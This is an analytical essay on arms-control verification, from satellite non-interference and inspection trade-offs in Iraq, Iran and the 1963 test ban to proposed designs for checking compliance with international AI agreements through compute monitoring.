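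The Reagan administration did not revive talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons. It said publicly that such limits would be too hard to verify. Gleason writes that its main reason, which it did not want known, was that it hoped to put missile interceptors in space and the limits might have covered those too.

### International monitors

An international monitoring body cannot retaliate in kind. It usually has no satellites, and it works on the territory of the states it monitors. Russia has been the main suspect in three well-known cases, although the evidence varies considerably between them.

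**Drones in Ukraine.** In 2014 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes Russia, Ukraine and the United States, sent unarmed monitors to report on the fighting in eastern Ukraine. They used drones to watch areas that were too dangerous to visit or that armed men would not let them enter. A ceasefire document of September 2014 banned all foreign drones from the area around the front line except the monitors' own.

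The mission's daily reports record frequent interference with these drones, which the mission often assessed as "probable jamming". According to the reports, the source could have been kilometres away in any direction, so a single incident seldom showed who was responsible. In July 2018 a drone recorded four types of Russian-made electronic-warfare system that could have caused such interference. They were near Chornukhyne, in territory that Russian-backed separatists held.

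On 27 October 2018 the mission lost a long-range drone that was following a convoy of trucks at night, in territory outside government control near the Russian border. The mission had also seen an anti-aircraft missile system in the area. It reported what the drone had recorded but did not say who was responsible. France and Germany said the evidence suggested that Russia and the separatists were responsible.

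In April 2021, while Russian forces were gathering near Ukraine, jamming kept a long-range drone of the OSCE monitoring mission from taking off. No one ever established who was responsible. The OSCE acts by consensus, and the mission closed in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, because Russia would not agree to extend it. Russia could therefore be suspected of the jamming while holding a veto over the monitors' mandate.

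In April 2018, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, was dealing with the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and a reported chemical attack at Douma in Syria. In October, the Dutch defence ministry published the most detailed account of what happened in The Hague that April.

According to the ministry, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, arrived on 10 April with diplomatic passports. They parked a hired car at a hotel next to the OPCW, with equipment in the boot for breaking into the OPCW's wireless network. On 13 April, before they could break in, Dutch intelligence officers stopped them, seized the equipment and put the men on a plane to Moscow. The men had bought train tickets to Switzerland, where a laboratory at Spiez analysed samples for the OPCW.

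The Dutch published photographs of the men, their passports and their equipment, which makes this the best-documented of the three cases. Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said the men were on a routine trip. The United States charged the four men and three other GRU officers in October 2018, but no court has tried them. No evidence shows whether they wanted to read the inspectors' files or alter them. Either could harm verification. A government that knows what inspectors have found can prepare its denial, and even the possibility of tampering gives it a reason to reject the result.

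**Radiation stations after Nyonoksa.** On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed several people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network to detect nuclear tests, and its seismic and low-frequency sound stations detected the explosion. Other stations in the network filter radioactive particles from the air and could have helped identify what had exploded.

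The CTBTO said that the particle stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data on 10 August, followed by those at Bilibino and Zalesovo on 13 August. The Russian operators reported communication and network problems. Lassina Zerbo, the CTBTO's head, later announced that Dubna and Kirov were working again and supplying the missing data. Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sending data was voluntary and that the accident was no business of the CTBTO.

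Four monitoring stations failing independently within a week of the explosion would be a remarkable coincidence, although one fault in a shared communications system could have silenced several of them. The public evidence doesn't prove that Russia switched them off. If it did, it gained little, because its own weather service later published a list of short-lived radioactive substances that pointed to a reactor, and the United States concluded that the explosion had happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile.

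Ryabkov had a legal argument, because the test-ban treaty has not entered into force. Even if it had, a state could stop data about its own activities without interfering with a foreign satellite, because the monitoring stations are on its territory and its technicians maintain them.

### What ended in February 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It also provided for up to 18 inspections a year, regular data exchanges, notifications when weapons moved, displays of new weapons, and a commission for disputes. Much of this had stopped before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections ended in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The United States then withheld its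 data in response.

When New START expired, the legal limits on warheads and launchers ended, as did the duties not to interfere with satellites or hide weapons from them. Russia's suspension of the treaty had already put those duties in some doubt. A separate 1988 agreement still requires the United States and Russia to notify each other of ballistic missile launches.

American satellites still provided useful information without inspectors. In January 2025, nearly five years after the last inspection, the State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. Smaller violations would be harder to find, especially extra warheads on existing missiles.

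Intelligence estimates are likely to become less precise as the old inspection data ages. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview collection *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, predicted that military commanders would respond by asking for more weapons. If an estimate of 1,550 Russian warheads widened from plus or minus 50 to plus or minus 300, a cautious planner would prepare for 1,850 instead of 1,600, even if Russia had added none.

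Some legal protection remains. Gleason and Riesbeck point to Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires states to act in space with "due regard" for the interests of others and to consult them before doing anything likely to cause harmful interference. Many lawyers think deliberately disrupting another country's satellite would break this duty. But the article does not mention treaty monitoring and sets up no commission to hear complaints. International telecommunications rules also forbid harmful radio interference, but largely exempt military radio equipment. Destroying a satellite might count as an illegal use of force under the United Nations Charter, but that argument is much weaker for dazzling its camera with a laser for a few seconds.

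Gleason and Riesbeck expected that no treaty would explicitly ban interference once New START ended. They overlooked the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which bans interference as well as limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In 2010 Krepon warned that if the Senate rejected New START, the ban on interference would depend on this "long-forgotten" treaty and on two others that Moscow might leave, covering intermediate-range missiles and conventional forces in Europe. Those two have since collapsed. The test-ban treaty renews automatically, and neither government is known to have given notice to end it.

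A treaty's ban on interfering with monitoring protects only the sensors used to check that treaty. Governments have never said which sensors those are, and a satellite that photographs missile silos can also photograph a test site. This vagueness has caused many disputes, but it might now give American and Russian satellites some protection if either government chose to rely on it.

### A satellite agreement and inspections without inspectors

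Gleason and Riesbeck suggest separating the non-interference rule from limits on weapons. The United States and Russia could sign an agreement that only banned interference with monitoring satellites. If the Senate was unlikely to approve a treaty, they could sign a non-binding memorandum instead. Other countries could join later, or the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could adopt the rule together. Neither side would have to change much, because the proposal keeps a practice that both followed for decades.

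An agreement not to interfere with monitoring satellites might be easier to reach if each country listed the satellites it wanted protected. That would settle one of the old disputes, but it would also show a rival which satellites were important and imply that any others could be attacked. Commercial satellites would be especially difficult to deal with because governments now buy many of their images from private companies. In 2022, a Russian diplomat told the United Nations that civilian satellites that help Ukraine's armed forces could become legitimate targets.

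Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose keeping the New START limits and checking them from space. Their model is SALT II, which both superpowers observed until 1986 without routine inspections. Modern satellites can count silos, submarines in port, bombers and the garrisons of mobile missiles. New silos are especially hard to hide. An American Minuteman silo needed a hole about 24 metres deep, which left roughly 1,100 cubic metres of earth to dispose of.

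Satellite photographs do not show whether a closed silo holds a missile. Morić and Korda therefore want each side to help the other's satellites, which they call "cooperative technical means". One government would choose a silo, and the other would open it while a satellite passed overhead. Crews could cover any parts they wanted to keep secret. Mobile launchers and bombers would carry markings that a satellite could read. A country could also uncover the warheads on a missile so the other side could count them, but the count would only be a maximum because the satellite could not tell real warheads from decoys.

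Commercial satellite images may not be sharp enough for every treaty-monitoring task. Morić and Korda show an image of a submarine with its missile hatches open, in which they cannot tell whether the objects inside are missiles or water seals. Government satellites take sharper images. A classified one that President Trump posted online in 2019 showed details about 10 cm across.

Such a system would depend even more on the non-interference rule, because satellites would have no inspectors to back them up. Suppose that satellites have an 80% chance of catching a violation and inspectors have an independent 50% chance. If interference cuts the satellites' chance to 40%, the risk of missing the violation rises from 10% to 30% with inspectors, and from 20% to 60% without them.

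Morić and Korda reply that inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that a refusal to cooperate is often a better sign of cheating. If a government agreed to open silo doors on request and then kept making excuses, its rival would have reason to suspect cheating even without a photograph. Their plan is less intrusive than New START, which may make it easier for Russia to accept, but both governments would still have to want an agreement.

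The United States and Russia have so far not reached an agreement. Putin offered in September 2025 to observe the New START limits for another year, though the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that this would have been without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea but then declined it and called for wider talks that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). In August 2026 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two countries were not discussing the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*How the American "Better" Became the Enemy of the Good*, title translated).

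Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to begin a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement set out no steps towards limits on nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

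## Why inspection can help an attacker choose targets

An inspector who visits a missile base to check for banned weapons may also learn where the guards stand and how the crews communicate. A government that fears attack may therefore keep inspectors out even when it is obeying the treaty. Its rival cannot easily tell whether it is hiding banned weapons or protecting information that would help an attacker.

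In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that states won't give a rival enough access to rule out secret cheating, because that access could also help the rival win a war. Building weapons is expensive, so two rivals should usually prefer an agreement that gives each what it would have gained by arming, without the cost. Fear of secret cheating is the usual explanation for why they don't agree, but it is incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival look wherever it liked.

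### The least access that works and the most that is safe

Let *m* be the minimum transparency needed to make cheating a bad bet, and *s* the most that the inspected side can safely allow. Above *s*, the inspecting side would learn so much that it would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the agreement. A deal that depends on inspection is possible only if

*m* ≤ *s*.

Transparency here can be measured as the chance of catching a secret weapons programme in a given year. A simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's model shows what determines *m*. Suppose the programme costs *k* a year and has a chance λ of succeeding each year. Success is worth *G*, and the state loses benefits worth *S* if the deal collapses. Cheating does not pay as long as

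[λ + *m*(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the deal collapses if the new weapon appears or if inspectors find the programme first, and the right side is the expected gain. With *S* at 10, *G* at 50, *k* at 1 and λ at 10%, inspectors need a 33% chance of catching the programme for the expected loss to match the expected gain. If λ rises to 15%, they need a 59% chance.

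| Situation | Least needed (*m*) | Most that is safe (*s*) | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow programme, few other secrets nearby | 33% | 50% | Possible |
| Faster programme | 59% | 50% | Impossible |
| Faster programme, with a device that hides other secrets | 59% | 70% | Possible |
| Slow programme beside a command bunker | 33% | 25% | Impossible |

Rivals can avoid the risks of inspection if their own intelligence services already reveal enough about each other's forces. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the shipyard. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspection because inspectors would have found its stocks of war material dangerously low, and France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

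Coe and Vaynman find that a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspectors could learn only whether a state was complying. This assumes that both sides want to save the cost of competing. Green's evidence that American leaders used arms control to steer the race towards their own strengths suggests that governments sometimes want an advantage as well. Coe and Vaynman answer that even a state seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible. However, a deal that gave one state superiority would require its rival to accept inferiority.

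The theory is also hard to test because nobody can measure *m* or *s* directly. After any failed negotiation, a scholar could say that *m* must have been too high. Coe and Vaynman guard against this by looking for officials who discussed the trade-off at the time, and they find many. The arms races they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

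### Weapons that resemble civilian goods

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe ask why some technologies are harder to control than others. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so they look at two more specific features. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish the military version from the civilian one. If the two look alike, inspectors need closer access, which raises *m*. The second is how widely armed forces and industry use the technology. Wide use lowers *s*. For example, an inspector checking a civilian drone factory for armed drones might learn about weaknesses in many other military drones, as well as the company's trade secrets.

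| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on national intelligence or limited inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and space weapons since 1970: no agreements |

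They call the bottom-right group the "dead zone". Biological weapons also belong there. States did ban them, but without any system of verification.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 cases covering 24 technologies, some in more than one period. They judged that 23 cases strongly supported their theory and that none contradicted it. But they did the grading themselves, and some grades are generous. For example, they counted the lack of any treaty on motor vehicles as strong support, although governments may have had little interest in limiting these vehicles.

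A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so a ban on anti-satellite weapons would need inspections to tell the difference. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that these inspections could reveal extremely sensitive information. But it also wanted to avoid a ban because it hoped to put missile interceptors in space.

The two studies differ on why the superpowers agreed to limit missile launchers in 1972, after negotiations to freeze missile numbers had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe say the missiles had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, but later they put their missiles in underground silos. Both changes made inspections less necessary, and they happened too close together to separate their effects with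 confidence.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven.

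Suppose there were 20 unexplained tremors a year, inspectors chose among them at random, and a visit always showed whether a tremor was a secret test. If one was a test, three inspections would have a 15% chance of finding it and seven would have a 35% chance. If five were tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 60% with three inspections and 92% with seven. The value of the extra visits therefore depended on how much cheating Washington expected. Better instruments could also have raised the chance of detection. If they had left only five tremors unexplained, three inspections would have had a 60% chance of finding a single test.

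Soviet officials argued that compulsory inspections would be used for espionage. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman cite a top-secret paper prepared for the American arms-control agency in 1963. Its writers thought the Soviets' main worry was that access to their territory might give the United States more information about targets and so improve its ability to strike Soviet weapons first. The paper gives an American view of Soviet fears, but its writers had no obvious reason to excuse Moscow.

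The treaty signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where a ban would have needed inspections. The trade-off explains that result well, but it explains the gap between three and seven visits less convincingly. Once Moscow had accepted three visits, four more would have exposed somewhat more territory but no new kind of secret. The two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work, which could have mattered more to Soviet security than the number of visits.

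Daley thinks both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could accept. He draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification to describe how opponents of a test ban could stress that a state could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was, so opponents could always demand more inspections, which would make the Soviets more worried about spying.

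### UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to confirm that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq often obstructed the inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign that it still had something to hide. After the 2003 invasion, investigators concluded that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended the programmes by 1996.

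Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. The United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA placed people in the inspection teams and reportedly used the teams' visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Inspectors had good reason to search his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but a visit could also reveal how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office posed the same problem because it both concealed weapons programmes and guarded Saddam.

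The evidence about Saddam's motives is unusually good because it includes captured recordings in which he and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at palaces and security sites, as it would if it feared a coup. But those were also plausible places to hide weapons, so an American analyst at the time could not have determined Iraq's motive from this pattern.

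Coe and Vaynman go further and claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off. This is harder to accept, because Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, which gave him another reason to limit what inspectors learned. Washington also wanted him gone, so it might not have accepted even a clean report. As Coe and Vaynman point out, American-led investigators did establish the truth after the invasion at a modest cost, but they worked in a country whose government had already fallen.

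### Iran before and after the 2025 strikes

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran gave inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) thorough access to reactors and uranium-enrichment plants. Coe and Vaynman note that it did not provide for monitoring the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives for a bomb. Inspectors there might have gathered information useful for an attack. Coe and Vaynman cite a 2015 article by Austin Long titled "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

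The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran ended the extra inspections in February 2021, largely to press for relief from American sanctions, and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022. Inspectors could therefore already see less when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency's remaining inspectors left. A few returned in late August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power reactor, but they did not go to the bombed enrichment plants.

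Iranian officials accused the IAEA of helping Israel, which the agency denied. No public evidence shows that the attackers needed IAEA inspectors to find their main targets. Western governments had known about the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow for more than 15 years. Inspection reports could still have helped the attackers judge which parts of a plant were active and how much uranium the plant held.

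Inspections became more dangerous for Iran after the strikes. The IAEA had estimated that Iran held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, but could no longer confirm where it was. An inspector who found the uranium could reassure other governments that Iran was not turning it into bombs, but might also show Israel where to strike next. The attacks therefore raised *m*, because the missing uranium made close inspection more urgent, and lowered *s*, because Iran had more reason to fear another attack.

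The case also qualifies Vaynman and Volpe's view that states can usually accept nuclear inspections because these reveal little about their other forces. Inspections can still reveal information about the nuclear sites themselves, which is a risk for a country whose enemies want to bomb those sites.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones that it had smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks. Some people then claimed on social media that New START had required Russia to keep its bombers in the open, where satellites could see them. If so, a rule meant to reassure the United States would have helped Ukraine find its targets.

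Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, says in Meduza's *Untangling Operation 'Spiderweb'* that the claim is wrong, because the treaty let both countries keep bombers in hangars or under other shelters. A country had to display an aircraft in the open only if it wanted to declare the aircraft eliminated. Podvig also thought Ukraine needed no special intelligence, since "a person sitting on a hill with binoculars" could have confirmed that the bombers were there. The drone operators reportedly chose their targets themselves.

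Meduza says that Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* describes the 41 as destroyed. The Missile Matters article, written soon after the attack, also reports that analysts at Janes, a defence-intelligence company, had confirmed at least 22 as destroyed or heavily damaged. The Ukrainian and Janes figures may not measure the same thing, since a drone can hit an aircraft and damage it in ways that a satellite photograph does not show.

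The bombers can carry nuclear or conventional missiles, and Russia was using them to attack Ukraine. Missile Matters assumes that Russia lost about 20 strategic bombers, at least 18% of the fleet. Those 20 would be only about 3% of the roughly 700 missiles and bombers that Russia deploys for long-range nuclear use. Most of the rest are missiles on land and in submarines, which are better able to survive an attack. Russia therefore had little reason to think it was losing its ability to retaliate.

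Treaty monitoring did not help the attacker in Spiderweb, but the attack may make future monitoring harder. Governments now know that cheap drones can destroy bombers parked outside, so they will be more reluctant to accept a rule that bombers must be kept in the open, which New START was wrongly said to contain.

### Limiting what inspectors learn

**Managed access** restricts where inspectors can go, when they can visit and what they can see. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors could demand the same access to American factories. The CIA suggested having no inspections at all. The United States eventually asked for continuous access to only one Soviet missile factory.

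The Soviet view of the danger changed too. At a 1986 Politburo meeting on conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would "see all that shame", meaning the poor state of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him. They had come to think that inspections would embarrass the army without helping the Americans defeat it. This change in view raised *s* without any new technology. Vaynman's later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home can make arms control possible.

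Managed access works best when a state can make the banned weapon in only a few known places. It would have helped less in Iraq, where inspectors most needed to search the buildings that Saddam most needed to protect.

**An information barrier** is a device that examines an object but reveals only whether it complies. The Soviet missile factory made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and had previously made the SS-20, which it banned. The two missiles had identical first stages, so American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the missile's closed container. Inspectors could then tell which missile was inside without learning its other details. The Soviets later complained that the scanner recorded images several centimetres larger than the two sides had agreed.

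Even a device that gives only yes-or-no results can reveal a secret if inspectors are free to change the question. Ten tests of whether a missile is longer than a length the inspectors choose could narrow its length to about a thousandth of the original range. The two sides therefore need to agree on a fixed question in advance. Daley, writing about limits on AI, adds that the inspected side should be able to check what a monitoring system has collected, kept and passed on. The inspecting side, meanwhile, worries that its host may have rigged the device to give a yes.

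An independent body could do the barrier's job by examining everything and reporting only violations. Both sides would have to trust it to keep their secrets and to report any violations it found. They might not, because the CIA used the inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence, and Russian officers were caught outside the chemical-weapons inspectors' headquarters in The Hague.

Remote monitoring keeps foreigners out of sensitive buildings, but it limits what a treaty can control. The 1972 agreement counted silos and submarine launch tubes because satellites could see them but not the missiles inside. Satellites can also find targets, so remote monitoring still carries a military risk, but the monitored state gives away little that its rival could not have learned anyway. Daley warns, though, that better software could draw more secrets from the same images and records, including old ones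 that a rival has stored.

In a voluntary demonstration, the inspected state chooses what to reveal. The United States, for example, has cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the Arizona desert for satellites to photograph. West Germany worried that nuclear inspections would allow industrial espionage, but it accepted them in the 1960s, partly because they would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb and so had given the Soviets no reason to attack.

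A demonstration can prove that a particular weapon no longer exists, but it is poor evidence that the government has no others. A government that destroys 100 missiles in public could have hidden ten more. To rule that out, inspectors would need access to places the government had not chosen to show them.

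## What AI verification depends on and how it could be attacked

No treaty yet limits how powerful an AI system a country may build or use. Such a treaty could cap the size of training runs, the long calculations in which developers build a model from large amounts of data. It could also ban data centres that governments have not declared, to prevent secret training, and forbid deploying a model until it passes agreed tests, such as one that measures how much it would help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

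Most proposals for checking such rules rely on monitoring compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives several reasons. Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of compute, and the chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can withhold, whereas anyone can copy data or an algorithm. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Counting chips still leaves the difficulty that Vaynman and Volpe found with cyber weapons, because the same chip can run software for a hospital or an army.

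Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. If better methods each year halved the compute needed to build a given model, then after five years a developer could stay within a fixed limit and still build a model that would originally have needed 32 times that limit.

Developers can also split up training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an analysis which found that the training of BLOOM, a large language model, could in theory have been split into 58 smaller runs. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using computers on different continents. Monitors may therefore have to watch small data centres as well as large ones.

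### Verification-critical capabilities

A verification-critical capability is a sensor, device, institution or skill without which nobody could check compliance with an AI agreement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking into four tasks, which can be put as questions:

1. Did the declared training runs and outputs happen as the owner claims?
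2. Do the declared models pass the agreed tests?
3. Does the declared work account for everything the known data centres did?
4. Is anyone using hidden data centres or scattered chips?

A capability is critical if losing it would leave one of these questions unanswered. It is less critical if the verifier has another, independent way to answer the question.

### Finding the chips

Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Inspectors could track chips by registering each one at these facilities and later counting the chips at each data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which they think a state could hide too easily. But millions of AI chips already existed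 in 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of their locations.

A verifier can also check a chip's location remotely by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge was sent must come from within 1,500 km of the verifier. The method relies on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted that key could make another device answer instead.

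Satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment and measure its heat, and electricity records can show how much power it uses. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists these among the methods that require the suspected state to grant little or no access. These methods work best on large sites. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, 50,000 chips would need 75 megawatts, but 5,000 would need only 7.5, which an ordinary factory might use. Power use does not reveal what the chips are calculating. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would mistake other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation, for AI training.

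Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and check that nobody has bypassed the monitoring equipment. Whistleblowers can reveal a site that inspectors don't know about, but their value depends on how many people share the secret. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87% for a project with 200 staff and 18% for one with 20.

### Checking what the chips do

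*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, devices that copy the data passing along a cable, on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would turn the data into hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from the data. Nobody can work out the data from its hash, but changing even one character of the data produces a different hash.

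The verifier would receive only the hashes, while the owner kept the data. Later the verifier could pick a hash at random and demand the data that produced it. The owner could not substitute a harmless file, because that file's hash would not match.

Somebody then has to examine the data without revealing the owner's secrets. One proposal is a jointly trusted data centre, which both sides would build and guard. Its computers would confirm that the data matched the hash, repeat the declared work, and report only whether the work was allowed. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring how much of a data centre's output can't be predicted by a permitted calculation. The smaller that amount, the less room the owner has to hide the results of secret work in the output.

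Secure hardware could produce similar evidence inside the chip. Some AI chips already support confidential computing, which keeps data hidden while the chip works on it and certifies which program ran. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on data they did not want to show each other. But companies developed confidential computing for commercial use, and Harack thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China.

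### Three designs and their assumptions

In a much longer Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that verification will be difficult. In their scenario, developers can train large models across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work that a treaty also covers. Either confidential computing or network taps would produce the hashes, and a neutral data centre would check the data behind them. This works only if both sides can inspect the hardware and watch it continuously, and if neither can penetrate the neutral data centre.

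Baker and colleagues put more emphasis on redundancy. Their six layers are security features in the chips, network taps, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. If each had an independent 50% chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time.

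The layers that depend on chips, taps and sensors still need substantial research. The other three layers alone would miss the violation 12.5% of the time. They could also fail together, because a government that frightened its staff into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. The design covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a MIRI working paper, assumes that rival states will not trust each other's chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without altering its layout. Each side and a third party would therefore install their own computers in a sealed room at the monitored site. The computers would all check the same sample, and the result would leave the room only if it was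 the same on every computer. Both sides would need to trust only simple parts that an inspector can examine under a microscope, such as glass fibres that split a beam of light.

The owner's confidential data would never leave the site, so nobody would have to build a neutral data centre, but guards would have to protect many sealed rooms. The system would also not find a secret data centre. Cankaya published the draft partly so that experts could point out its mistakes.

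| | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| What both sides must trust | The neutral data centre and the hardware they have inspected | Varies by layer | Simple optical parts and physical security |
| Place for checking samples | Neutral data centre | Small trusted clusters of computers | Sealed room at the monitored site |
| Search for hidden data centres | Mainly satellites and intelligence | Mainly intelligence, whistleblowers and interviews | Not covered |
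| Most damaging failure | A breach of the neutral data centre | A cause that defeats several layers at once | A breach of physical security |

The designs agree on many points, but they are not independent of one another. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford report and Baker's, Scher helped write the Oxford report, and Cankaya thanks Scher and Baker for their comments.

Scher and Thiergart want designers to assume that states may spend billions of dollars on subverting the monitoring. Cankaya would ideally like the monitoring to cost less than 1% as much as the hardware being monitored. For a $10 billion data centre that would be less than $100 million, so a cheating state could easily spend more on defeating the monitors than the verifier spent on them. The verifier's advantage is that a state trying to cheat in secret has to get past every check.

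### Cheating and outside attack

The monitored state and an outside attacker could both use the four forms of counter-targeting, though not in the same way.

| Form | The monitored state | An outside attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying | Wrecks a monitor or stored records and calls it an accident | Sabotages a joint data centre or its connections |
| Holding at risk | Keeps the ability to cut off monitors or expel inspectors at a critical moment | Plants a hidden flaw in the equipment for later use |
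| Blinding or deceiving | Supplies false records or moves work to undeclared chips | Corrupts results so that an honest state appears to be cheating |
| Denying access | Delays visits or punishes whistleblowers | Threatens inspectors or blocks supplies of monitoring equipment |

A cheating state has the equipment on its own territory, but Cankaya points out that it would have to make the equipment produce believable results as well as break it. If the state only switched off a tap, the verifier would notice that the hashes had stopped.

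An outsider that wants the agreement to collapse can be much cruder. It may not need to hide the damage, as long as the two parties blame each other. Cankaya argues for random checks on the grounds that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection, multiplied by the cheat's loss if detected, exceeds the expected gain. An outsider that can hide its identity faces little of that loss. Sabotage of a rival's AI project, as envisaged in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime, might also damage monitors.

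The inspecting state could also misuse the system by using its devices to steal a model. The monitoring might still work, but the model's owner would then have the reason Coe and Vaynman describe for refusing inspection.

Ansari considers tampering during manufacture a more serious threat from powerful states than attacks on individual chips. Even a powerful state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, but a flaw inserted in the design or at the factory could spread through a whole production run.

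### How many checks are enough

A verifier does not need to repeat all of a data centre's work. Suppose it divides the work into segments, such as single answers from a model or single steps of training. If a share *p* of the segments is illicit, and the verifier checks *n* of them at random with a test that never misses illicit work, its chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1% of segments are illicit, the chance of finding at least one with 300 random checks is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If an attacker disables half the checks, the chance falls to about 78%.

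| Checks completed | 1% of work illicit | 0.1% of work illicit |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 78% | 14% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

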